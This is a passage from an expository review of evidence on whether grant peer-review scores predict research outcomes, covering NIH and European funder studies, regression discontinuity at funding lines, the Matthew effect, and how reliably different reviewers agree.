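Several studies within individual NIH institutes had already produced mixed results. Jeremy Berg, then the director of NIGMS, published one of the first on the institute's blog in 2011. According to Gallo and Glisson, he found a moderate correlation between the scores of 789 grants and their publications and citations. Fang and colleagues cite a later analysis by Berg of more than 400 applications to renew existing grants, which found no correlation between percentile scores and publications. Renewal applications come from laboratories that have already held a grant, so the projects may differ less in promise than grants in general.

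*Percentile Ranking and Citation Impact of a Large Cohort* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2014) also found no relation between scores and citations, in 1,492 new heart and circulation grants. The researchers, at the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), measured citations per million dollars, citations within two years of publication, and early citations to each grant's most cited paper. None of these fell steadily as scores got worse, although an exploratory analysis suggested that grants with the very best scores might be an exception.

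The sample was large enough to detect a correlation of 0.09 in most cases, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Differences in what the researchers measured are a more plausible one. Papers in the NHLBI study had only two years to collect citations, while Li and Agha counted citations through 2013. The NHLBI researchers also studied only new projects, but 44% of the grants in Li and Agha's sample were renewals.

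The 2009 economic stimulus let the same institute fund applications that had missed the payline. *Citation Impact of NHLBI R01 Grants* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2015) compared 165 of these grants with 458 that had met it. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2018) lists this comparison among the studies that found no association between rankings and citations. The comparison widened the range of scores only a little, because the institute still did not fund applications that its reviewers had rated poor.

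Some of the same researchers then tried to explain why their results differed from Li and Agha's. In *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, Lauer, Danthi and colleagues (2015) studied 6,873 new NHLBI grants from 1980 to 2011 and counted the papers that were cited more often than 90% of comparable papers. Grants with better scores produced somewhat more of these papers, although the AUC was only 0.52. When they divided the number of papers by the money spent, the relation with scores disappeared.

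Suppose a grant at the 5th percentile receives $2 million and produces ten highly cited papers, while a grant at the 15th receives $1.6 million and produces eight. The better-scored grant produces 25% more of these papers, but both produce five per million dollars. If better scores bring bigger budgets, scores can predict total output even if the reviewers have no insight.

Differences in award size are a serious problem for Li and Agha, who reasoned that money could not explain their results because every grant in the sample had been funded. Their main models do not control for award size. The problem is more pressing because Lindner and Nakamura found that NIH made larger cuts to grants with worse scores.

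However, dividing by cost has its own bias. Gallo and Glisson point to research suggesting that each additional dollar yields less as grants get larger. If so, a large project will look inefficient next to a small one even if reviewers were right to prefer the large one. It would be best to compare grants of similar size, because a funder with a fixed budget needs to know whether the money would have produced more elsewhere.

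In *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) studied an unnamed US biomedical program outside NIH that had funded 227 of 2,063 applications. Scores correlated moderately with citations, adjusted for the papers' age. The research came from the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which runs peer review for funders and so had an interest in the result.

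Gallo and Glisson, who work at the same institute, later used these data to examine which projects had failed to publish anything. A third of the projects had published nothing, even though a typical award was $1 million over four years. These failed projects had a median score of 1.9 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5, compared with 1.7 for the others. Failures tended to be less common at better score levels, but the trend was statistically significant only when the researchers left out one unusual score level. Reviewers may have had some sense of which projects would fail, but many of the failed projects had scores that looked excellent.

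Gallo and Glisson also describe a study of New Zealand's Marsden Fund, which supports basic research and reviews proposals in two rounds. Gush and colleagues (2017) studied 1,263 proposals that had reached the second round and found no relation between reviewers' scores and later citations. Reviewers had already removed the weaker proposals in the first round, so this is another case of range restriction.

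Two European studies used expert ratings of the finished research instead of citations. In Spain, Claveria and colleagues (2000) found that scores given to 2,744 health research proposals predicted the ratings of the results. Mutz and colleagues (2015) found a moderate correlation between proposal ratings and ratings of the results for 1,689 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. Expert ratings of results are closer to what funders care about than citations are. But if experts at both stages admire the same people or the same style of research, their ratings will agree even when neither group is right. Gallo and Glisson caution that the Austrian ratings may not have been independent.

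### The applicant's record as a rival predictor

A funder could also judge applicants by their past work instead of their proposals. At the National Institute of Mental Health, Doyle and colleagues (2015) followed 1,755 new grants awarded between 2000 and 2009. Percentile scores did not predict publications or citations, even after the researchers adjusted for grant size and length. The investigators' earlier funding and publications predicted citations moderately well. Gallo and Glisson cite similar work at NHLBI and describe past citations as one of the strongest known predictors of future ones.

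NIH had already used panel scores to select these grants, so range restriction probably weakened the correlation for scores more than the correlation for past records, as it did with the two tests in Dunbar and Linn's example. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a formula based on past papers would choose better than a panel.

A scientist with a large laboratory and a famous name will probably be cited often whichever project a funder supports. A scientist's past record can therefore predict future citations without helping a funder choose between two projects that the same scientist might propose. It also doesn't help in judging applicants who have published little, and a funder that relied on it would keep rewarding the same people.

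Reviewers' ratings do not seem to simply reflect applicants' publication records. Cabezas-Clavijo, Robinson-García and colleagues (2013), in *Reviewers' Ratings and Bibliometric Indicators*, compared ratings of 2,333 applications to Spain's national research plan with the applicants' earlier publications. Successful applicants had better records, but ratings correlated only weakly with past productivity. The rest of the variation in ratings could reflect insight into the projects or noise.

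Li and Agha's results are the best evidence that some of the scores' predictive power comes from reviewers' insight, because scores still predicted citations when applicants had similar records. Their estimates show that panels know something a formula based on those records would miss, but not whether panels predict better than the formula. A funder could use both, and would then have to decide whether the extra information is worth the reviewers' time. Li and Agha did not estimate how much time reviewers spend.

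### Two literature reviews and their different verdicts

Two 2018 reviews of this research reached conclusions that sound different. Gallo and Glisson reported that most of the 48 studies they reviewed found at least some predictive validity. Guthrie and colleagues examined 105 papers for Canada's main health research funder and concluded that peer review is "at best only a weak predictor" of future performance. They gave this finding their second-highest rating for strength of evidence, which meant that several well-conducted studies agreed.

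The reviews used different standards. Gallo and Glisson counted a study as positive if it found any level of validity, so a tiny correlation in a huge sample was enough. They call Li and Agha's correlation moderate, although it works out at about 0.09. Guthrie and colleagues asked whether peer review can select the best research, which is a much higher standard.

They also counted different studies. Guthrie and colleagues drew their conclusion about citations and publications from eight studies, six of which they describe as finding no association and two as finding a weak one. Four of the eight came from overlapping teams at NHLBI, so they are not independent confirmations. The reference list omits three studies that found better scores went with better results, namely Li and Agha, Berg's 2011 analysis and the 2014 study by Gallo and colleagues. Including them would have made the evidence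 less consistent.

The two reviews can describe the same study differently. Guthrie and colleagues list Fang and colleagues under "no association", although Fang and colleagues reported a small correlation. Guthrie and colleagues also put a Dutch study of early-career grants in that group, while Gallo and Glisson report that its funded applicants outperformed the unfunded applicants as a whole, but not the best unfunded applicants.

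Gallo and Glisson's total is also less favorable to peer review than it first appears. Only 14 of their 48 studies lacked an unfunded comparison group, and ten of those 14 found some validity. But six of the ten measured something other than the publications or citations of funded grants. Two compared scores with applicants' earlier publications, one looked at who got academic jobs, and three measured commercial success or experts' ratings of the finished work. The other eight of the 14 did compare scores with the publications or citations of funded grants, and four found a relation while four found none. One of the four negative studies is Fang and colleagues' analysis. Another covered fewer than 50 National Science Foundation grants, too few to detect a weak relation.

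The largest samples all point to a real but small relation between scores and later output, and the size of that effect matters more than the even split. Gallo and Glisson conclude that reviewers can separate poor proposals from better ones, but not necessarily good ones from great ones. Studies of funded grants alone cannot do much to test the first half of that conclusion. The evidence for it comes mainly from comparing funded applicants with rejected ones, and the funding itself may have caused part of the difference between them.

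## Applicants just above and just below the funding line

Funded applicants usually publish more than rejected ones. This may be because reviewers chose the better projects, or because the grants paid for more research. Researchers can separate these explanations with regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. If a funder funds every application up to the 20th percentile, an applicant at the 19th gets a grant and one at the 21st gets nothing, although the panel rated them almost the same. A large difference in their later work is therefore probably an effect of the grant.

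### The jump and the slope

Suppose that funded applicants at the 19th percentile publish 10.0 papers on average and unfunded applicants at the 21st publish 9.0. Suppose also that, among applicants on the same side of the line, output falls by 0.05 papers with each additional percentile point. The two-point difference in score then accounts for 0.1 papers of the one-paper gap, and the funding accounts for the other 0.9.

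The sudden drop at the funding line (the jump) measures the effect of funding, while the gradual decline on either side of it (the slope) measures how well the scores predict results. With a slope of 0.05 papers per percentile point, grants at the 1st percentile yield 0.9 more papers than grants at the 19th, which is as much as funding adds.

The panel gave near misses and narrow wins nearly the same score, so a valid score would predict nearly the same results for both groups. If the two groups do equally well, that shows the grant made little difference. It would be evidence against the scores only if outcomes were also similar across a wide range of percentiles.

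The design assumes that applicants on either side of the line are otherwise alike. Researchers test this by comparing what the two groups had published before the decision, when the grant could not have had any effect. The assumption would fail if applicants could move their own scores across the line, but they don't control their scores, and at NIH the line usually depends on the budget and the other applications. The result applies only to applicants near the line. A grant might help an applicant at the 60th percentile much more or much less.

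The slope is harder to interpret than the jump because applicants with better scores may also have stronger records and reputations. Among unfunded applicants, the slope can also reflect later grants, which those who came close to the funding line are more likely to win.

Some studies therefore estimate the effects of scores and funding together. *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output*, by Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, does this for the Marsden Fund by comparing funded and unfunded teams, accounting for the panel's evaluations and the teams' earlier output.

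### What a grant adds to output

The best-known use of the method on NIH grants is *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007), which covers 54,742 R01 applications from 1980 to 2000. The analysis had to allow for the fact that the funding line did not fully determine who received a grant. Institutes funded some applications out of order, and many rejected applicants revised their proposals and tried again. Of the applicants above the line, 96% eventually received the grant, as did 24% of those below it.

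Jacob and Lefgren used a variant called fuzzy regression discontinuity, which relies only on the side of the line where an application first fell. For example, if being on the winning side raises the chance of a grant by 50 percentage points and average output by half a paper, then a grant adds one paper on average. Comparing the eventual winners with everyone else would have mixed the effect of the grant with the judgment of staff and the persistence of applicants.

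They estimated that an R01, worth about $1.7 million, added 0.85 papers over five years to an average of 14.5. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.07 fewer papers to 2.77 more. A simpler analysis that controlled for the score, the applicant's background and earlier publications gave an estimate of 1.18 more papers. The journal version, *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (2011), describes the effect as one additional paper, or 7%. Postdoctoral fellowships had a larger relative effect, adding 0.86 papers to a base of about 4.6.

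Jacob and Lefgren's explanation is that scientists who are denied an NIH grant often find money elsewhere. Papers by unsuccessful applicants were as likely as those by winners to acknowledge at least one source of funding. Their 7% estimate therefore compares an NIH grant with the applicant's next-best option, and science could lose more than 7% of its papers without NIH. The figure also may not apply to other funders. Saygitov (2014), in *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, notes that studies have found widely varying effects of grants on productivity.

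When funding itself has little effect on output, comparisons between funded and rejected applicants are more informative about peer review. In Jacob and Lefgren's data, controlling for applicants' scores, backgrounds and past output cut the raw gap in papers by more than half. Most of the gap therefore came from differences between the applicants, so the panels had at least favored people who would go on to publish more.

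This reasoning is limited because the confidence interval includes effects as large as 19%. The estimate also leaves out applicants who would have won on a second attempt if first rejected, since the first decision did not change whether they got the grant. These applicants may have had the best projects among those near the line.

*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) followed people who applied to early-career schemes at the UK's Medical Research Council from 2006 to 2016. Its main analysis covers 814 applicants who reached the final board, half of whom won funding. The study weighted the applicants to make winners and losers alike in age, publications, citations, earlier grants and other recorded traits. The winners later had more research income, but no more papers or citations.

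Weighting can adjust only for differences that appear in the finalists' records, so any remaining gap in citations would combine the effect of the award with whatever the board had seen in the proposals. The gap was close to zero, with a 95% interval from about 0.10 standard deviations in favor of the losers to 0.16 in favor of the winners. Even if the award had no effect on citations, a gap of 0.16 would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.10 between the board's ranking and later citations. The board probably had little ability to pick the finalists who would be cited most, beyond what their records already showed. An earlier stage of review had removed more than half of the applicants, so this result doesn't show whether reviewers could recognize weak proposals.

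The effect of winning funding may differ between women and men. Women who won funding were cited about a quarter of a standard deviation more than women who lost, while men showed no such effect. However, the samples are small, so chance could explain the difference between the two estimates.

### Early grants and later grants

In each competition for the Dutch national research council's early-career grant, every winner has a better score than every loser. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers. Later, 26% of the narrow winners won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. No other neighboring ranks differed significantly. After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in grants, not counting the original €250,000 award,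 and they were more likely to become full professors (28% against 19%).

This is the Matthew effect, and it makes later grants a poor test of reviewers' judgment, because reviewers would get credit for the part of the applicants' later success that the award itself had created. The jump at the funding line accounted for 40% of the roughly €450,000 difference in later funding between the best- and worst-ranked applicants.

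By contrast, the ranking did predict publications and citations, as better-ranked applicants had more of both after the competition. Neither jumped at the funding line, so the grant had not measurably increased them.

However, the ranking was just as closely related to what applicants had published before the competition. This suggests that panels largely recognized strong records, and that scientists with strong records continued to do well. A funder could have learned much of what the ranking showed without reading the research plans. The panels may still have had some foresight. Scientists' success changes over time, so a ranking based only on past citations would normally match later citations less well than earlier ones, but this ranking matched both equally well.

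Near misses won fewer later grants partly because fewer of them chose to apply. Only 40% applied for a mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. Bol and colleagues found that this was not because near misses had left academia or moved abroad. Among those who applied, about 25% of the near misses and 44% of the winners succeeded. The difference in application rates therefore explains between a third and a half of the gap in later grants. The rest could come from panels favoring previous winners, or from the time and money winners had to prepare a better second proposal.

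A team at the Research on Research Institute repeated the analysis with 109,624 applications to 14 programs run by six funders in Europe and North America. Of the applicants who had won an early-career grant, 26% later won another from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who had lost. Among applicants close to the line, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the overall gap therefore reflects differences between the applicants rather than the effect of the first grant. The difference near the line is far smaller than the 16 points Bol and colleagues found, and it varied by funder. At Canada's health research agency, applicants who narrowly lost won later grants more often than those who narrowly won.

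The team also used a statistical model to estimate the effects for all applicants, including those far from the line. For an applicant of average quality, the chance of applying again within five years was 36% after a win and 29% after a loss. An earlier win did not raise the scores of later proposals, and may have lowered them slightly. According to this model, winners accumulate grants mainly because they keep applying, rather than because reviewers favor them.

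The finding about applications is more secure than the finding about reviewers. The model estimates each applicant's quality from citations and review scores, and under some assumptions about how these are related, an earlier grant does improve later scores. The team also couldn't track people from one funder to another, so a rejected scientist who won a grant elsewhere looks the same in the data as one who gave up.

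Both teams suggest telling applicants who narrowly missed funding how close they came. Vincent Traag, one of the replication's researchers, told Times Higher Education that funders often report only whether a proposal was successful (*Help ‘near miss’ researchers reapply for funding, says study*, 2025).

### Near misses who later did better

Rejection might also help some scientists. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, studied 561 narrow winners and 623 near misses who were new to applying for NIH grants. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 characteristics measured before the decision, including publications and citations. The winners' grants averaged $1.3 million over five years.

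Over the next ten years, the two groups published similar numbers of papers per person, but the near misses' papers were cited more. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners. The near misses' papers averaged 32.3 citations, against 27.0 for the narrow winners' papers, even though the near misses had received an average of $290,000 less from NIH.

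These figures cover only scientists who later applied for or received another NIH grant. Wang and colleagues estimated that a single near miss raised a scientist's chance of disappearing from the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points. They argued that the setback had probably made those who stayed better scientists. Rejection may instead have changed which scientists were left to compare.

For example, suppose there are 100 narrow winners and 100 near misses. In each group, 50 scientists do work that produces highly cited papers 20% of the time, and the other 50 do work that produces them 10% of the time. If all the scientists publish equally often, an average of 15% of each group's papers will be highly cited.

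Ninety of the winners stay, 45 stronger and 45 weaker scientists, so their average remains 15%. Among the near misses, 45 of the stronger scientists stay but only 30 of the weaker ones do, because a rejection is more discouraging when the research is also going badly. The 75 near misses who stay average 16%, so they appear to outperform the winners even though nobody has improved.

Regression discontinuity does not solve this problem. Applicants just above and just below the line are alike on the day of the funding decision, but the comparison starts later and includes only those who remain. Whether someone remains depends on both the decision and how the research is going. Statisticians call a variable with two causes a collider, and selecting people by it can create a correlation between unrelated causes.

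Wang and colleagues tried to account for this by removing the narrow winners with the fewest highly cited papers relative to their output until the same share of each group remained. The gap shrank but did not disappear. They also found no significant difference before the decision between the near misses and narrow winners who later stayed. The selection in the example above produces a gap of one percentage point, but the real gap was 2.8 points, so selection would have to be stronger to explain all of it.

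The replication team showed how the removal test could fail when selection is strong. Suppose there are 100 near misses and 100 winners, with ten stars in each group. Only ten near misses apply again, and all of them are stars. Twenty winners apply again regardless of how their work is going, so on average only two are stars. Removing the ten weakest winners leaves ten people in each group, but the near misses still have ten stars and the winners have two. This objection matters most when few people apply again, as in the replication data.

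The replication data also fit the selection explanation. Among applicants near the line who applied again five years later, the near misses' papers from the intervening years were cited at 6.35 times the average for their field, compared with 3.90 times for the narrow winners'. When the team counted everyone near the line, including those who hadn't reapplied, the two groups showed no clear difference in citations. If rejection had improved the near misses who reapplied, those who didn't reapply must have done worse by about enough to cancel out the gain, a coincidence that the selection explanation doesn't require.

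The advantage was statistically significant only at the Austrian Science Fund, and it did not appear at any funder when the team looked at applications ten years apart instead of five. A general benefit from rejection is therefore unlikely, though some individuals may still have gained from it.

Whichever explanation is right, the result is weak evidence about how well panels predict success, because near misses and narrow winners had almost the same scores. A more relevant comparison in Wang and colleagues' data is between near misses and clear winners, whose scores were well above the line. The clear winners had much better records before the decision, but the two groups performed about the same over the following ten years. At face value, the scores reflected past success but didn't predict future success. But this comparison again included only the near misses who had stayed, so selection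 could have hidden a real advantage for the clear winners.

### Comparisons with the best rejected applicants

Other researchers have asked whether funders reject people who are better than those they fund. *Past performance as predictor of successful grant applications* (van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff, 2007) compared the Dutch social science council's decisions on applications from 2003 to 2005 with the applicants' recent publications and citations. It was too early to measure what the applicants did next.

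*A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* (Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar, 2009) added results from the three years after the application and also included two European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) programs for young life scientists. For each set of winners, the researchers chose an equal number of rejected applicants whose earlier papers had the most citations on average, and called them the "best rejected".

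The table shows the results for psychology, where the council funded 119 of 370 applications. It uses the h-index, the largest number h for which a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each.

| Psychology applicants | Average h-index for papers before applying | Average h-index for papers after applying |
|---|---|---|
| Funded | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All rejected | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Best rejected | 4.1 | 3.5 |

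Economics followed the same pattern. At EMBO, the winners published more than the best rejected applicants, but their papers usually had fewer citations. Bornmann and colleagues concluded that both funders removed the weakest applicants but were less successful at ranking the strongest. They cite similar evidence from Sweden, where a study of the top 8% of applicants to a research foundation found only slight differences in productivity between winners and losers.

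It is very hard for a panel to do well in this comparison, because the researchers used past citations to select the best rejected applicants. Given the numbers in psychology, a panel's ranking would need a correlation of about 0.5 with past citations just for the winners' average to match that of the best rejected applicants, assuming rankings and citations are both normally distributed. A panel that judged research plans on their merits would have no reason to follow past citations so closely.

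The later results reflect worse on the panels. The best rejected psychologists stayed ahead on average even without the grant, which suggests that a funder interested only in citations might have done better by ranking applicants on their records. But most of the later differences in psychology and economics were not statistically significant, and three years is a short time to collect citations.

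Bornmann and colleagues also counted individual errors. They called an award an error if the winner's h-index was no higher than the median rejected applicant's, and a rejection an error if the applicant's h-index was at least as high as the median winner's. Judged by later results, between 52% and 63% of the decisions in psychology and economics were errors.

Even a random draw would produce errors at least half the time under this definition. Ties count as errors, and they are common when a typical h-index is 2 or 3. The observed rates are therefore close to what chance would produce. Winners still did better on average than the rejected applicants as a whole, so the decisions may have carried some information, but not enough to predict much about any one applicant.

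### Grants that the 2009 stimulus paid for

Comparing funded applications from both sides of the usual funding line gives a cleaner measure of how results vary with ranking. Since all of them received money, any remaining difference in results comes from the projects and the people. The 2009 stimulus made this comparison possible at NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, where Danthi and colleagues found no association between rankings and citations.

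The stimulus grants were shorter and had smaller budgets than the ordinary ones, but their citation impact per million dollars was statistically indistinguishable from that of the ordinary grants. In his study of rejected conference papers, Wang points out that this does not show that the two groups of projects were equally good.

The sample was too small to rule out a meaningful link between review scores and citations. If the stimulus grants had scored ten points worse on average, and citations fell as much per point as in Fang and colleagues' larger data set, the expected difference would be 96 citations, or 0.16 standard deviations. With 165 stimulus grants and 458 ordinary ones, chance would typically move the difference by about 0.09 standard deviations, so a study of this size would detect the expected difference less than half the time.

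Measuring citations per dollar may also have favored the stimulus grants, because they were smaller. The result is therefore consistent with scores near the payline predicting nothing or predicting as well as they did in the larger data set. But it makes a steep drop in quality just past the payline unlikely, so an institute with some extra money could probably fund the next applications on its list without getting much less for each dollar.

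## How far reviewers agree with one another

Scores near the funding line could fail to predict results even if every reviewer had some foresight, because equally capable panels might rank the same proposals differently. A funder's choice would then depend partly on which panel it convened. Researchers can test for such disagreement without waiting for citations or patents, by comparing the scores that different panels give the same proposals.

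Noise in reviewers' scores weakens the correlation between those scores and later results. The correlation cannot exceed the square root of the scores' reliability, so for scores with a reliability of 0.20 it could be at most about 0.45, even if the average opinion of all qualified reviewers predicted those results perfectly.

### How agreement is measured

Most studies measure reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in reviewers' scores that comes from differences between proposals rather than from disagreement about the same proposal. It is also the expected correlation between the scores two randomly chosen reviewers give the same proposal.

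Suppose a funder sends three proposals to two reviewers each. Proposal A gets a 1 and a 3, B gets a 3 and a 5, and C gets a 5 and a 7. The averages are 2, 4 and 6, which have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 4. The two scores for each proposal have a variance of 2. Averaging two scores halves this, so disagreement alone would give the averages a variance of about 1. The remaining 3 comes from differences between the proposals. The intraclass correlation is therefore 3 ÷ (3 + 2), or 0.60.

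Now suppose the proposals are more alike. A gets a 2 and a 4, B a 3 and a 5, and C a 4 and a 6. Each pair of reviewers is still two points apart, but the averages are 3, 4 and 5, with a variance of only 1. Disagreement between reviewers would produce that much variance on its own, so the intraclass correlation is zero.

A low intraclass correlation can mean that reviewers disagree a lot or that the proposals differ little. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Reviewers of the same application gave closer scores at the Foundation Dam than at any of the other funders, but the Foundation Dam also had the lowest intraclass correlation, because its scores varied the least overall.

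### Sending the same proposals to new reviewers

In the 1970s, critics in Congress portrayed the National Science Foundation (NSF) as an "old boy" network, and the National Academy of Sciences asked a group at Columbia University to examine NSF's peer review. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) describes the best-known result, which Cole, Cole and Simon published in 1981. They collected about a dozen new, independent ratings for each of 150 proposals in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. NSF had usually consulted four or five reviewers per proposal, and had funded half of the proposals and narrowly rejected the rest.

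The new average ratings correlated with NSF's own at 0.60 to 0.66, but they would have reversed the funding decisions on 25% to 30% of the proposals. Tossing a coin for each proposal would have reversed about half the decisions, so the reviewers did much better than chance.

For a given level of agreement between two panels, each would reject a larger share of the other's funded proposals when funding is more selective. If the panels' scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.63, and each panel funds half of the proposals, each would reject about 28% of those the other funds. If each funds only the top 10%, that share rises to about 59%.

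Having very few reviewers makes the outcome depend more on luck. Wang cites a study by Mayo and colleagues (2006) in which the top-ranked proposal in a competition would have missed the cutoff between 9% and 35% of the time, depending on which pair of reviewers read it.

Graves and colleagues (2011) estimated the role of luck at an Australian funder without recruiting new reviewers. To imitate panels with different members, they repeatedly drew scores at random from those that panel members had given. According to Wang, 59% of the 620 funded applications missed out on funding in some of these draws. Only 9% of all 2,705 applications were funded in every draw.

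The 59% figure is easy to misread, because an application that lost in one draw out of a hundred counts the same as one that lost in half of them. Guthrie and colleagues report that the outcome could change for 29% of all applications. About three-fifths lost in every draw, so the panels were consistent about most of the applications they rejected.

### What panel discussion adds

Many funders bring reviewers together to resolve their differences. *'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this works by staging four NIH-style panels. The panels used 42 scientists who had reviewed for NIH and 25 real cancer research applications with the applicants' names removed. A retired NIH review officer chose the applications and assigned the reviewers. Most reviewers who answered a survey afterwards rated the meeting as very similar or identical to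 a real one.

Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like the intraclass correlation and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Discussion increased agreement within panels, where alpha rose from an average of 0.09 before the meeting to 0.67 for the final scores, but reduced agreement between panels, where alpha fell from 0.23 to −0.05.

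One application shows how this could happen. In two of the panels, the assigned reviewers had given it an average of 3.0 before the meeting. After the discussion in one panel, all three announced a 4. The chair remarked that this was a very favorable score given such serious concerns, and all three changed to a 5. That panel's final score was 50, on a scale from 10 (best) to 90 (worst), while the other panel's was 30. NIH's percentile scores can correct for a panel that scores every application strictly, but not for the effect of a remark about one application.

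Only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel, so the exact figures are uncertain. The typical gap between the highest and lowest panel averages for the same application grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points on the nine-point scale, but the increase fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

In a larger test in Finland, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly divided 30 reviewers into two panels and gave both the same 65 health research applications. The two panels' scores after discussion agreed no more closely than the averages of their members' earlier scores. A funder could therefore have skipped the meetings and obtained an equally reproducible ranking by averaging the individual scores.

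Guthrie and colleagues report that the two Finnish panels agreed on 65% to 69% of applications, and that agreement was 73%, 75% and 83% in three other comparisons of independent panels. These percentages are hard to interpret without the funding rate. Two panels that each chose a fifth of the applications at random would agree on 68% of them, mostly on rejections.

Wang cites a study by Carpenter and colleagues (2015) in which discussion moved about one application in ten across a likely funding line, more often down than up. Some of these changes may be improvements, for example when a specialist points out a flaw that the others missed. But if discussion mainly corrected such errors, separate panels should agree more closely after it, and neither experiment found that they did.

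### When agreement appears to be zero

Pier's group published a more alarming result in 2018. According to Boudreau, they analyzed 83 ratings that 43 reviewers had given 25 applications before any discussion, and found an intraclass correlation of 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval that ran up to 0.14. They concluded that the outcome depended more on which reviewer an application got than on the research it proposed. Other researchers have cited the paper as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

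However, all 25 applications came from projects that NIH eventually funded. Sixteen were funded on the first attempt, and the other nine were early versions that NIH rejected before funding a revision. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) showed how misleading such a sample can be. It used preliminary scores for 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, including those that never reached discussion. The intraclass correlation was 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three.

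Erosheva and colleagues then ranked the applications by average score, dropped the weakest and re-estimated the reliability of a single reviewer's score. The estimate fell to zero when they kept less than about 70% of the applications, although no scores had changed. The same happened with 72 applications reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. They also explain that when each proposal has only two or three reviewers, the standard estimation method can give exactly zero even if the true reliability is higher.

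This disproves the claim that NIH review is completely arbitrary, but range restriction may not explain all of Pier's result. Erosheva and colleagues used the same scores to pick the best applications and to measure agreement. An application stayed in the sample only if its own reviewers had liked it, which narrowed the spread of average scores more than the spread of true quality. But in Pier's study, NIH panels had already selected the applications before new reviewers scored them.

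Suppose those panels were as reliable as the average of three reviewers, and that quality and errors are both normally distributed. New reviewers scoring the top 18% of applications should then have an intraclass correlation of about 0.21, above the upper end of Pier's interval. Removing the applicants' names may have lowered agreement further, if reviewers usually agree partly because they know the same reputations. The reviewers and applicants were also volunteers, and 25 applications is a small sample.

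Reviewers agree poorly about strong applications, whether the true figure for agreement is 0 or 0.2, and a selective funder has to choose among these applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* compared pairs of reviewers using a hypothetical cutoff for funding. The pairs agreed on the funding decision for 81% to 82% of the weaker applications, but for only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise did not agree more often.

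Funded grants differ greatly in how much their papers are cited, so either reviewers cannot see what causes those differences, or the causes arise only after the work has begun.

### How many reviewers would be enough

A funder can make its scores more reliable by averaging more reviewers. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of n reviewers when one reviewer's reliability is r:

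reliability of the average = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If one reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.20, the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.6 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.43, and the average of ten has a reliability of 2 ÷ 2.8, or about 0.71. Each additional reviewer improves reliability less than the one before.

The formula also explains how the correlation between average NSF ratings could exceed 0.60 when single reviewers agree so little. If single-reviewer reliability is 0.20, the average rating from four or five reviewers should have a correlation of 0.61 to 0.65 with the average from twelve, almost exactly what Cole, Cole and Simon found.

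Many researchers treat a reliability of 0.75 as the minimum for an important decision. The table shows how many reviewers each funder would need to reach it. The reliability figures come from Erosheva and colleagues and from Hesselberg and colleagues.

| Funder | Applications | Reliability of one reviewer | Reliability of the average used | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 2,076 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 6 |
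| Norwegian Cancer Society | 1,050 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Research Council of Norway | 21,627 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Foundation Dam | 1,716 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 14 |
| Australian Research Council | 2,331 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 15 |

The Australian figure would probably be higher if the data had included the weakest fifth or so of applications, which the funder removed before sending the rest to reviewers. Even so, every funder in the table would need more reviewers than the three to five it typically uses.

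Wang cites a study of 1,561 reviews of 280 applications by Sorrell and colleagues (2018), which found that having more than four reviewers did not materially improve how well their average score predicted the funding board's decision. The board saw those same reviews, so the study did not measure whether a new set of reviewers would give the same average.

Whether reviewers' agreement is judged good also depends on the choice of threshold. Erosheva and colleagues call NIH's 0.61 good, using a scale where "good" starts at 0.60. Hesselberg and colleagues found similar figures, 0.50 to 0.65, but considered them too low because their standard for "good" starts at 0.75.

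Going from three reviewers per proposal to ten would raise the correlation between scores and results by about 29% if one reviewer's reliability is 0.20, and by about 17% if it is 0.34. To do this, NIH, which already has more than 31,000 reviewers, would need either about 100,000 or a much heavier workload for each. No threshold can settle how many reviewers to use, so an agency would have to decide whether a correlation of, say, 0.23 instead of 0.19 justifies taking that much time away from research.

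A finer scoring scale would hardly help. *The effect of the scale of grant scoring on ranking accuracy* modeled reviewers who used different numbers of categories and found that scales with more than five categories lose very little information, and NIH's scale already has nine.

### Why reviewers disagree, and what averaging can fix

Some reviewers are harsher than others. This doesn't affect the ranking if the same people score every proposal, but if each proposal goes to different people, an applicant who gets two harsh reviewers is at a disadvantage. Averaging scores from more reviewers reduces this disadvantage, and a funder can also correct for it by comparing each score with that reviewer's usual scores.

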